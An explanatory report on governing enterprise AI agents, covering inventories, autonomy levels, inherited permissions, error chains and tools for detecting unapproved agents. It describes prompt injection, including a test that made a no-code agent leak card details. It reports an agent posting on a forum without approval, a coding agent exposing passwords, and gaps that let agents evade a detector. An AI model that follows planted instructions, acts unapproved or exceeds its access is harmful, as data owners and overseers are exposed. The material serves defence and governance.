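# Governing large numbers of enterprise AI agents: inventories, agent cards and explanations

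## What enterprise AI agents are and why they multiply

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions for tools to carry out. The model is the same kind of program that runs a chatbot, taking in text and producing text, but an agent adds a loop around it. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as ones that search the mailbox, look up a customer or update a record. The model names a tool in its output, the software runs that tool and feeds the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as finished. An agent with access to the mail and payment systems can therefore send a refund letter and pay the refund, whereas a chatbot that drafts the letter leaves a person to send it.

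Definitions of an AI agent vary in strictness. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) includes any software system that contains an AI model and takes actions in an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, requires at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and the ability to change things as well as read them. A company that counts every assistant with a document attached will therefore report many more agents than one that applies the Index's test.

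### Building an agent without programming

A low-code agent is one that someone, usually an employee who is not a programmer, builds in a visual or form-based tool such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce or Zapier. Of the 13 enterprise platforms that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 have a canvas for laying out the agent's steps. One of these, HubSpot's Breeze, also supplies ready-made prompts with fields to fill in.

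A hypothetical insurer has about 2,400 known agents. One of them, built by a claims supervisor, triages claims by reading each new one and choosing its queue.

1. She chooses a trigger, the event that starts a run. A trigger can be a person typing a request, a time of day or a change in some system. Hers is the arrival of a claim form in a shared mailbox.
2. She writes the instructions in ordinary English: check that the policy was in force on the date of the loss, send simple claims to the fast queue, send anything involving an injury to a senior handler. This text does the work of program code, except that the model interprets it afresh on every run and fills in whatever she left vague.
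3. She connects data and tools. From a menu she picks the mailbox, the policy database and the claims system, and signs in to each with her own account.
4. She tries the agent on a few old claims, corrects the instructions, and publishes it. From then on it is live, and she can share it with colleagues.

According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), agents in large companies usually run under their creator's account, so the triage agent that signs in at step 3 can open whatever the supervisor can. This is called permission inheritance, where an agent gets the access rights of the person who built or runs it. Under the opposite rule, least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. An agent with too much access has a larger blast radius, meaning everything that could be harmed if the agent failed or an attacker took it over.

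Agents often connect to tools and data sources through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The owner of a system sets up one MCP connection point, and any agent that follows the standard can use it. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of the 30 products they studied.

Agents can also call other agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which 6 of the 30 products supported, has each agent publish an A2A card, a machine-readable file that tells other agents how to call it. This is different from an agent card, which is a short standard document saying what an agent does, who owns it, what it can reach and how autonomous it is. Orchestration is how agents assign tasks to one another and combine the results. The invented insurer's triage agent, for example, might pass an odd-looking claim to a fraud-checking agent and use the reply to pick the queue. *One in five enterprises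 can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports from VentureBeat's own research that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once. One vendor's console is unlikely to show what happens on the other two.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They divide it into five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting internally built agents by risk, uses the same scale. The table applies the scale to paying supplier invoices.

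| Level | User's role | Paying supplier invoices |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The clerk works through the pile and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as reading the total off a scanned page. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The clerk and the agent agree a plan and split the pile. The clerk can edit the agent's work or take it over at any moment. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk which budget an unusual invoice belongs to. The clerk can comment and request changes. |
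| L4 | Approver | The agent handles the pile alone. It stops only when it is stuck or when a payment needs the clerk's approval. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent pays invoices as they arrive. The clerk can read the log and has an emergency off-switch. |

The task is the same in every row, and the model and tools could be too. On this account, autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent is at L1 if it must wait for its user at each step, while a weak one can run at L5 on a narrow task. Autonomy is also separate from the reach of an agent's tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator.

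The "user" on this scale is whoever issues the request, which may be another agent, so an L2 rating does not guarantee that a person is involved. Other scales also use the same terms differently. In *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of rival definitions, the roles describe the AI rather than the user, so "consultant" is level 2 there and level 3 here. The same review describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the many products that Staufer and colleagues place at L5. I think the two use "autonomous" differently. An invoice agent, for example, can be L5 simply because the clerk has no way to intervene.

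An agent's level can also change when it goes live. While the invented insurer's supervisor was building the triage agent, she read every output and corrected the instructions, which is L1 or L2 work. Once the agent is published, she no longer checks each output, though nobody decided that she should stop. An incoming email now starts each run, and the agent changes an entry in the claims system without her involvement. If it began sending injury claims to the fast queue, a customer might notice before anyone at the insurer did. Staufer and colleagues found the same pattern across enterprise platforms, where agents operate at L1 to L2 during design and often at L3 to L5 after deployment. In HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, actions require approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without it.

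### How many there are

Nobody has a good count of enterprise AI agents. Official statistics mostly measure the use of AI in general. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used some form of AI in June 2026, and 49% of those with 250 or more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a Census Bureau survey to put the American rate at about 18% in April. *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, did cover agents, through telephone interviews with 3,500 firms in early 2025. About 16% used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one firm in ninety. The data is old for this subject, and because the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, DSIT warns that the results give no insight into AI use that the employer has not approved.

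The available estimates of how many agents companies have come from vendors. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 technology executives and estimated that large firms in the US and UK had 3 million agents, extrapolating from an average of about 37 per firm. Jitterbit, which sells integration and automation software, had a polling company survey more than 1,500 IT decision-makers in the US, the UK and Brazil. Jitterbit's *The State of Agentic AI & Automation* gives an average of 28 agents per business, and Jitterbit's benchmark report says respondents expected 40 by the end of 2026. Together, the two averages make "a few dozen" a fair guess for a sizeable firm that uses agents. But respondents can only count the agents they know about, and an average doesn't show how many agents the largest users have. Elsayed and Jones, who work for Credo AI, a seller of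 AI governance software, report that low-code tools have let some companies create thousands, which is also the scale of the invented insurer.

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) relies on usage logs from November 2025, which are better evidence than opinion. But it sets a low bar, counting an agent as active if it had one interaction with a user, or one run of its own, in 28 days. Microsoft also sells both the tools to build agents and the software to govern them.

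Forecasts are much larger. Gartner (2026), a firm that sells research and advice, predicts that an average Global Fortune 500 company will use over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Its announcement doesn't explain how it forecast this ten-thousandfold rise. The 2025 figure seems inconsistent with the averages above, which come from much smaller firms only months later, so Gartner is probably counting something different. Microsoft advertises its Agent 365 management product with a forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028, which comes from the research firm IDC and was sponsored by Microsoft. Both forecasts show little more than that the industry expects steep growth.

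A shadow agent is one used at an organisation without its approval or knowledge, and the figures on shadow agents are weaker still. The best-known figure, that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, comes from a January 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance with 418 responses. Token Security, which sells security for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The figure also counts enterprises, so it does not measure what share of their agents is unknown. Microsoft states that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents, but its footnote cites a survey of data-security professionals, not of employees at large. Gravitee's 47% refers to agents without active monitoring, many of which may be approved. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey for the software vendor AvePoint, measured lack of knowledge directly and found that 17.6% of organisations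 did not know whether staff were using unsanctioned generative AI, up from 6.3% a year earlier.

The best academic evidence on unapproved agents comes from *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one organisation reported unapproved use of chatbots, but the researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents. These are cautious, regulated businesses, and their leaders could describe only what they had noticed. Still, the contrast suggests that some of the alarm about unapproved agents is based on figures for chatbots.

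### Sprawl, and what came before it

Agent sprawl is growth in the number of agents that outpaces an organisation's ability to track and oversee them. *Gartner Predicts AI Agent Sprawl and Outlines Prevention Steps* (Mousicos, 2026) reports Gartner's definition, which stresses that different teams build agents without central governance. Sprawl depends on how well a firm tracks its agents as well as how many it has, so a firm with 2,400 agents and a reliable list has less sprawl than one with 60 agents and no list.

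Agents multiply because they are easy to build, employers encourage building them, and those no longer needed can still be triggered until somebody switches them off. Two employees with the same problem may also build separate agents. Responsibility for oversight is often unclear across departments. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Cisco, which sells monitoring software, 38% said their organisation had no clearly defined ownership of AI monitoring. In an earlier survey by Gartner (2025), 75% of respondents were at least piloting agents, and 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures to govern them.

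Companies had a similar problem earlier with "shadow IT", the spreadsheets, file-sharing accounts and small databases that employees set up without asking the IT department. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which tests a scanner for unapproved agents on company laptops, describes a similar kind of employee, who wants to be more productive, often does not know that a policy exists, and makes no effort to hide. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* instead compares the spread of agents to the earlier uncontrolled spread of user accounts.

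Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, repeats the old argument that blocking leaves a company worse off because employees who cannot work in approved tools will go around the controls. That is plausible, but the only organisation in the Australian interviews that had seen no shadow AI credited early and comprehensive blocking.

The comparison with shadow IT is limited because an agent can keep acting when nobody is using it. Unlike a forgotten spreadsheet, a forgotten agent with a trigger continues to read mail and change records with its builder's access. If the vendor switches to a newer model, the agent may also interpret the same instruction differently.

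### Explaining a model and auditing an agent

Most research on explainable AI is about why a model produced a particular output. A typical method, feature attribution, scores how much each part of the input contributed to the result. People who oversee agents tend to ask what the agent did and on whose authority. Suppose the invented insurer's triage agent sends a claim for a burst pipe to the fraud team. Feature attribution could show which words in the claim led the model to classify it as suspicious. To audit the agent, however, the insurer would need to establish which records it opened, whose account it used, which version of its instructions it followed, and what it changed or passed on to other agents.

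Even a perfect account of the suspicious words would not reveal that the agent had also opened the customer's medical file, and a complete record of the files might not explain the model's choice. Elsayed and Jones found governance staff shifting their attention from the model's reasoning to the agent's actions. They interviewed ten practitioners and drew on a survey of 370 executives, 76.1% of whom rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical. Ten interviews is a small sample, and Credo AI has a commercial interest in the answer, but the focus on actions makes sense for people who must say who was responsible.

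They divide the information these people need by when it becomes available. Design-time explainability is what an organisation can know before an agent runs. It includes the agent card, the dependency graph (a map of which agents, tools and data each agent can reach, directly or through others) and the agent's entry in the inventory, which lists the organisation's agents with an owner, location and status for each. The registry is the software service that stores the inventory and lets other systems query it. Runtime explainability is information produced while the agent runs: alerts, records of the user and permissions in force, and the decision trace, a linked record of the steps of one run, including tool calls and any reasoning text the model produced. In the burst pipe example, the dependency graph would have shown the invented insurer in advance that its triage agent could reach medical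 files, but only the trace could show that the agent had opened one.

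## What goes wrong: inherited permissions, chains of agents and missing owners

The triage agent in the burst pipe example could open a medical file because the supervisor who built it could. In their April 2026 study, Elsayed and Jones describe how staff who oversee AI at large companies worry about this kind of borrowed access, about agents that call other agents, and about agents that nobody answers for.

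### What governance staff fear

The fears come from the study's ten interviews with governance practitioners and other experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents. The percentages come from its survey of 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions.

Interviewees feared chain reactions between agents. One described a company's agent working with another firm's agent, which may then reach a fourth or fifth company through MCP without authorisation. Data could leak at the end of the chain, or one agent could cause another to do something harmful, without the person who made the original request seeing it. Such chains also make it hard to predict how changing one agent will affect the others.

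Letting an agent inherit its creator's permissions is a concern because people oversee the agent less closely than they oversee its creator, and anyone who takes over the agent can open everything the creator is allowed to open.

Interviewees also feared that nobody would be accountable for what agents do. An agent can act on false information before anyone sees it, and one that can change records as well as read them may do permanent damage, such as deleting a database. Interviewees wanted every agent to have a clear human owner who could stop it, and one insisted that a person approve any change to machinery settings. They also admitted that a company can hardly watch every decision of every agent.

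The survey asked executives what they would need to trust agents' decisions. Safeguards that automatically block an agent when it breaks a policy had the widest support, with 80.2% rating them critical or highly critical, followed by audit trails at 76.1%. The paper's 40% figure for human oversight of high-impact decisions counts only "highly critical" ratings, so it can't be compared with the other two. Elsayed and Jones write that blocking and audit trails had the broadest demand, so the share rating oversight critical or highly critical was presumably below 76.1%, but it could be well above 40%.

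Nearly everyone interviewed wanted an inventory before anything else. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one said. Interviewees also asked for agent cards (the paper includes a prototype), dependency graphs, decision traces and a way to stop an agent during a run.

The study is weak evidence. Its method section is one sentence long, and the paper does not explain how the authors found their interviewees, which industries or countries the executives came from, or how the questions were worded. No whole number of people out of 370 gives 76.1%, so some executives may have skipped that question. The authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance platforms, and the paper recommends that such platforms generate agent cards automatically. The paper also thanks Credo AI's governance experts for informing the findings, so it is unclear whether some of the ten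 interviewees were the authors' colleagues.

The study also records people's fears without counting how often any of them have come true. It is more useful as a list of mechanisms to check, which is possible because each depends on how agent software handles sign-ins, messages and ownership.

### How access passes from the builder to everyone else

An agent can give its users the builder's access, depending on how the builder connects each tool. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio describes two options. With end-user credentials, each user signs in, and the agent can open only what that user can already open. With maker-provided credentials, the agent signs in as its builder, regardless of who is using it.

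One of Elsayed and Jones's interviewees, who works in healthcare, described what the second option can lead to:

1. An employee who is allowed to see patients' health records builds an agent and connects it to the records system with her own sign-in.
2. She shares the agent with a colleague who is not allowed to see the records.
3. The colleague asks the agent about a patient, and the agent queries the records system with the builder's credentials.
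4. The records system checks the credentials, finds that the builder has clearance, and returns the record.
5. The agent puts the contents into its answer, and the colleague reads them.

The check at step 4 worked correctly but checked the wrong person, and nobody stole a password. If the records system logs only the account, the log will show an authorised employee opening a record. The colleague could also be another agent with less access. That agent would then hold health data it was never meant to have and could pass it on.

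Builders sometimes share their own access through an agent on purpose. Duffy (2026), a builder writing on a Microsoft support forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow, a system for managing support requests, through an agent. Duffy had read-only access, considered it sufficient, and wanted the agent to use it for everyone. A co-worker pointed Duffy to the maker-provided option, which allows this. That may be a reasonable choice for a read-only connection to harmless data, but Duffy made it alone, and a builder with access to salaries could choose the same option in the same menu.

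Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. It is a deputy because it acts with authority that somebody else gave it, and confused because it uses that authority for a person who lacks it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance written with partner agencies in four other countries, applies the term to deliberate misuse, where a user with few rights manipulates an agent with many. In its invented example, a procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Inherited permissions can also expose data without an attack, since the colleague in the healthcare case may have meant no harm. An attacker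 could exploit the same arrangement by making more harmful requests.

It is hard to tell how often agents run on their builder's credentials, and sources disagree even about the default. In a post about ten faults it repeatedly sees in companies' low-code agents, Microsoft (2026) says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials unless the builder changes the setting, which triggers a warning. The same post says that certain tools default to the builder's credentials. In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security vendor BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio defaults to the builder's credentials. He and Microsoft may be describing different tools. To find out whose credentials its own agents use, a company has to check each agent's tools individually.

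Pentyala (2025), who published a demonstration agent of this kind, shows the message that appears at publication. It is a fairly clear warning that anyone the agent is shared with can use the builder's credentials. But the message is shown to the builder, who wants to get the agent working, and not to the person responsible for the health records.

Administrators can forbid maker-provided credentials altogether. According to Microsoft's documentation, every tool call then needs a live user to sign in, so agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event will fail. The ban would stop the invented insurer's triage agent, which starts when a claim form arrives in a mailbox. The ban also applies immediately to every existing agent in the part of the system the administrator has selected. A company could keep its triggered agents in another part, where the ban does not apply, but it would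 first have to know which agents they are, and those agents could still use their builders' access.

Agents with too much access often have other faults. In an example from Microsoft's post, someone on a support team builds a help desk agent and connects it to internal tables of customer information. The builder then turns off the sign-in requirement, assuming that only employees will use the agent. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten faults. The post gives no figures for how many real agents have any of them, and Microsoft sells the software that detects them.

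### How errors and planted instructions travel

Agents that work together mostly pass each other text, and an error in that text looks the same as a correct statement. Suppose the invented insurer links five agents. One reads the claim form, the next checks the policy, and the others screen for fraud, set the payment and write to the customer. The first agent misreads the date of a loss as the day before the policy began. The second correctly reports that the policy was not in force on that date. The other three also work correctly from what they receive, and the customer gets a well-written refusal.

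Small error rates add up along such a chain. If each of the five agents is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right on a given claim is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904,

or about 90%. In 1,000 claims, about 96 would contain at least one mistake, compared with 20 for a single agent. With ten agents, the chance that all are right falls to about 82%. The 98% is only an illustration, and the calculation counts every mistake, including trivial ones and ones that a person would catch before any harm was done.

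Errors are independent when a mistake by one agent makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Errors by agents within one company often won't be independent, because many of the agents run on the same model and read the same documents. A badly written claim form that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. If five agents each get 2% of claims wrong, all five will be right on 98% of claims if their mistakes coincide exactly, and on 90% if their mistakes never overlap. The figure for independent errors, about 90.4%, is therefore close to the worst case.

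Shared weaknesses thus reduce the number of claims that go wrong, but they also make agents poor at checking one another. If the insurer adds a sixth agent to review the other five and runs it on the same model, the reviewer will tend to miss what they missed. The insurer might then treat the reviewer's approval as more independent than it is.

Errors are also not independent when one causes another. An agent that is right 98% of the time on correct input may do much worse when the input contains a false date. The number of wrong claims stays the same, because that claim was already wrong, but it now contains more errors and is harder to untangle. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a worse case, in which agents short of resources begin to make up results and the next agents in the chain accept them as true.

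A chain can carry a planted instruction in the same way. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it does not reliably keep the two apart. An outsider who hides wording in an email or document may therefore change what the agent does next, a technique called prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) compares an agent's tools to commands on a computer, which anyone who influences the agent's plan can indirectly run. In a test described in Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers used prompt injection to make a no-code agent leak card details and book a free trip.

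In a chain, an outsider can exploit an agent's valuable access without contacting that agent directly. The invented insurer's first agent reads mail from strangers and may have few rights. If it copies a planted sentence into its summary, the agent that sets payments will receive that sentence from inside the company. Filters on incoming mail will not check it at that point. The 90% calculation cannot be used to estimate this risk, because the attacker chooses the input and can keep trying until something works.

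### When the builder leaves

An orphaned agent is one whose owner has left the organisation or had their account closed. Suppose the claims supervisor at the invented insurer resigns. Personnel ends her contract and IT closes her account, but neither department's checklist includes the triage agent.

What happens next depends on how the agent signs in. If its connections rely on her account, closing the account should cut them off, and claims will pile up in the mailbox until somebody notices. Reopening the account is the quickest repair, but it leaves a former employee's access in use. If she pasted a password or access key into the agent's instructions, the agent may keep working after her account is closed. Microsoft's February post lists such embedded credentials as another of the ten faults it describes, partly because routine password replacement does not cover them. Agents that use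 each user's own sign-in will also keep working.

An orphaned agent that keeps working is harder to notice than one that stops. The supervisor's instructions define a "simple" claim, and when the insurer changes that definition, nobody updates the agent. Any warnings go to a mailbox nobody reads. A claims handler who sees an injury claim in the fast queue does not know whom to tell. An administrator could switch the agent off, but does not know what else depends on it.

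People who change jobs within a company create a similar gap that is harder to detect. Microsoft's query for finding orphaned agents looks for owners whose accounts are disabled. If the supervisor had moved to marketing, her account would still be active and the agent would appear to have an owner. But she would no longer know the claims rules and might not remember that the agent exists.

Unused agents can also be a risk. Microsoft's post warns that a forgotten agent's old connections may give it more access than current rules would allow, and that attackers look for such agents because security teams concentrate on the active ones. The post gives no example of a company harmed this way.

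### Documented incidents

The largest incident involving a company's own AI tool is the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, puts the loss at $6.3 billion. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the account Binance published on 3 November. In September, attackers posing as recruiters persuaded a software engineer to run a malicious file on a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to get into an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two more engineers' computers. On 29 October they used a software deployment credential from one of those two computers to run their own program, and Binance's wallets sent out the money within about four minutes.

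The AI tool was one of several elements in the attack, and in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, argues that it was the only new one. The fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and none of them needed a model. The attackers might have found another way to reach the two engineers. Still, Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that it considered the tool's access part of the problem. Muncaster's summary does not explain how the tool gave the attackers access to the other computers, or whether it was an agent in the sense used here. The case supports the fear about blast radius, since a tool that reaches many employees' computers can connect an intruder on one of them to the rest. It does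 not involve a low-code agent that lets other people use its builder's permissions.

In March 2026, a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which draws on internal messages and an incident report. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, which was flawed, and that this exposed large amounts of data to staff who were not authorised to see it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

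This is the clearest real case of an error passing downstream, although it passed to a person rather than another agent. The agent only posted on a forum and did not itself open the data to anyone. Few reviewers would consider permission to post dangerous, and a list of the systems the agent could change would have made it look nearly harmless. The case also weakens the idea that a person in the chain is enough of a safeguard, since the engineer never had the chance to approve the post and the employee who acted on it did not catch the mistake.

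Coding agents, which write and test software on a programmer's computer, have in some cases used all the access their users have. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer and exposed working passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. No attacker was involved; the agent could read the settings because the user could. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that agents had placed more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records or unreleased features. This exposure does not mean that anyone stole the data, but the agents belonged to technology firms, which ought to be better than most at controlling agents.

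For low-code agents, there is more evidence of the conditions for harm than of harm itself. In the case of Duffy's agent, a builder lent out access on purpose, and Microsoft reports the same setting in its customers' agents. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) covers similar findings about personnel records. The healthcare interviewee, however, described a possible breach, not one that had taken place. The long chains that interviewees feared, in which a fourth or fifth company's agent corrupts the first company's, also remain hypothetical, as does serious damage by an orphaned agent.

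The lack of public cases is weak evidence that these failures do not happen. A company has little reason to announce that one employee read another's files, and it may not find out. If a colleague reads a health record through someone else's agent, the system may log it as ordinary access by an authorised user.

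## Finding the agents an organisation already has

No single record lists every agent in an organisation, so a search has to combine several. It makes sense to start with records that name agents, continue with records that contain only indirect evidence of them, and question staff last, when there are specific findings to ask about.

### Where to look

1. Export the agent list from every agent-building platform. This is the best source on low-code agents, and it usually names the builder. It covers only the company's own account on that platform, and it can overstate the total. In Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Announcements at Ignite 2025* (2025), an administrator who had created a couple of agents found 148 listed, because the list included agents that Microsoft and other companies had published.

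2. List the accounts, access keys and permissions that software uses to sign in. These records can reveal agents on platforms that nobody thought to export. They don't separate agents from ordinary programs, and an agent that borrows its builder's sign-in looks like the builder. The invented insurer's triage agent would appear only as the claims supervisor.

3. Check the company's cloud accounts. A cloud provider's console lists the agents that developers made with its agent service, and the bill shows which teams pay for model use. An agent that a developer wrote from scratch looks like any other program on a server. If a team opened an account with its own card, the company's console won't show it.

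4. Search network logs for connections to AI services. *Detecting Shadow AI*, the November 2026 paper by Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis, explains the limits of this. Filtering software compares each destination with a catalogue. Microsoft's has more than 31,000 applications, but the software can't find one that is missing from it. The logs show that a laptop contacted a model provider, but not which program did so. Laptops outside the office may bypass the filter, and a model that runs on the laptop itself creates no outside traffic.

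5. Scan employees' computers. A software inventory shows installed products, but a home-made script has no installer. According to Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), the app inventory in Intune, its device-management service, covers only conventional Windows programs and Microsoft Store apps. Specialised detectors find more, but no laptop scan finds an agent that runs entirely in the cloud, as low-code agents usually do.

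6. Search code repositories, where programmers keep shared code, for the names of agent-building libraries. This can find an agent before anyone runs it. It doesn't show whether the code is in use, and it misses scripts saved only on a laptop. *AgentFlow* (2026) presents a more thorough scanner, which recovered more of the links between agents and their tools than two existing ones. But all 5,399 programs in its test were already known to be agents, so the test measured mapping rather than finding.

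7. Look through invoices, card payments and expense claims for AI subscriptions. They reveal what a department bought without asking IT, and they identify someone to question. They miss free tools and agents bundled with other software. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of those using AI at work used free public tools, and 42% used tools from their employer.

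8. Ask staff to declare the agents they have built or use. They can explain what an agent is for, and they may mention agents that left no other record. People also forget, and some conceal. In the same survey, 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI, although the question was not about agents specifically. A promise not to punish anyone who declares an agent gives people less reason to hide one.

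### Comparing the lists

Before merging the lists, the company has to decide what counts as one agent. Microsoft defines an agent on a laptop as a combination of user, device and agent type, so a coding assistant on 300 laptops makes 300 entries, but a low-code agent that 300 people share is a single entry in a platform export. Application identifiers and account names are more reliable for matching entries than agent names, since two supervisors can each build a "Claims helper".

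The disagreements between the lists are more useful than the merged list, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) also argues. If an agent appears on every list, somebody probably already manages it. Suppose the invented insurer finds an access key that is used every night to open the claims system but matches no registered agent. The program using it could be an agent on a platform that the search left out, or an ordinary data transfer that has run for years. The insurer can find out by checking who created the key, where the connections come from and which records they open.

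Other mismatches suggest different explanations:

| Present in | Missing from | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential records, with recent use | Platform exports | An agent on an unlisted platform, or an ordinary program | Trace who created the credential and what it opens |
| Platform exports | Credential records | The agent borrows its builder's sign-in, or no longer works | Check how each of its tools signs in |
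| Code repositories | Cloud accounts | An abandoned experiment, or an agent on somebody's laptop | Ask the programmer |
| Spending records | Every other list | A department bought the tool directly | Ask whoever paid |
| Staff declaration | Platform exports | The search left out a platform | Export that platform's list too |

### Detecting home-made agents on laptops

Short home-made scripts are hard to find in any of these records because they have no product name or vendor. Canale and Soulis asked whether a detector could recognise them by what they do. An agent on a laptop typically keeps a connection to a model open and runs commands on the computer, so a detector might flag any program that does both.

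But ordinary programs also do both. Canale and Soulis describe "behavioural twins", two programs that run the same commands with the same timing, except that one connects to a language model and the other to a different service, such as a public library of software packages. A detector that ignores which service each program connects to receives identical evidence about both, so it must either raise a false alarm by flagging both or miss the agent by flagging neither. The argument applies fully only to exact twins. Real agents may differ from other software in subtler ways, such as the rhythm in which a model's answer arrives, and Canale and Soulis leave these signals for later work.

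Their own open-source program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with identity. It scans a Windows computer every hour, as follows:

1. It compares the computer's open connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. Some providers, such as Anthropic, publish internet addresses reserved for their service. For the rest, the program consults the DNS cache, a temporary record of the internet names that the computer has recently looked up.
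2. It checks whether a program connected to a model has also started a shell, which is a program that runs commands. If so, it reports a probable agent.
3. It adds evidence from settings files, installed software and Windows' own history of which programs ran. The catalogue includes 39 known AI tools.
4. If the evidence is strong enough and the tool is unapproved, it shows the user a notice.

It never reads prompts or the contents of files, and a scan takes about 0.15 seconds.

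Canale and Soulis tested it on one laptop against three simpler methods. They wrote 12 synthetic agents that imitated the connections and commands of real agents but got no answers from a model. They added three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as a program that calls a model but has no tools. They also included nine benign workloads: three behavioural twins, five routine programming tasks and a script whose settings mentioned an AI service that it never contacted. The table gives the majority result of five runs made with an ordinary user's rights.

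| Method | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, script-running programs only | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins, as expected. They also flagged a routine software package installation. Matching product names found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

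Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. The program detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11. Canale and Soulis had also corrected earlier versions that failed on five of the same cases. Each scan ran seconds after an agent started, when the evidence was freshest. The program raised no false alarms on nine workloads, but even if these were a random sample of office software, that result would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as one in three.

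Scans can miss an agent that connects to its model only intermittently. In a separate experiment, an agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. It showed up in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, or 37.5%. If that agent worked through an eight-hour day, and the hourly scans were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be 1 − 0.625⁸, or about 98%. If it worked for only an hour, it would face a single scan. Repeated scans can also keep missing an agent when both run at regular intervals. In all five administrator runs of the main test, the scans fell when this agent's connection was closed.

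Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can identify those services only while their names are in the DNS cache, where entries lasted five minutes at most. An agent that holds one such connection open for an hour will usually escape an hourly scan. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an intermediary missing from the catalogue. Someone could use any of these gaps to hide an agent.

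### Why one search is not enough

New agents appear after any search, and some may be the work of other agents. Canale and Soulis model what this could do to the number of unapproved tools, a category that includes scripts and connections as well as agents. Without agents, employees adopt tools at some rate, a share of those tools disappears each month, and the total levels off. With agents, some of the tools create further tools. If X is this month's total, next month's is

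(1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that the company removes or staff abandon each month, φ is the share of tools that are themselves agents, and σ is the number of new tools each of those agents creates a month. A is the number of employees using unapproved agents, and ρ is the number of tools each of those employees makes a month.

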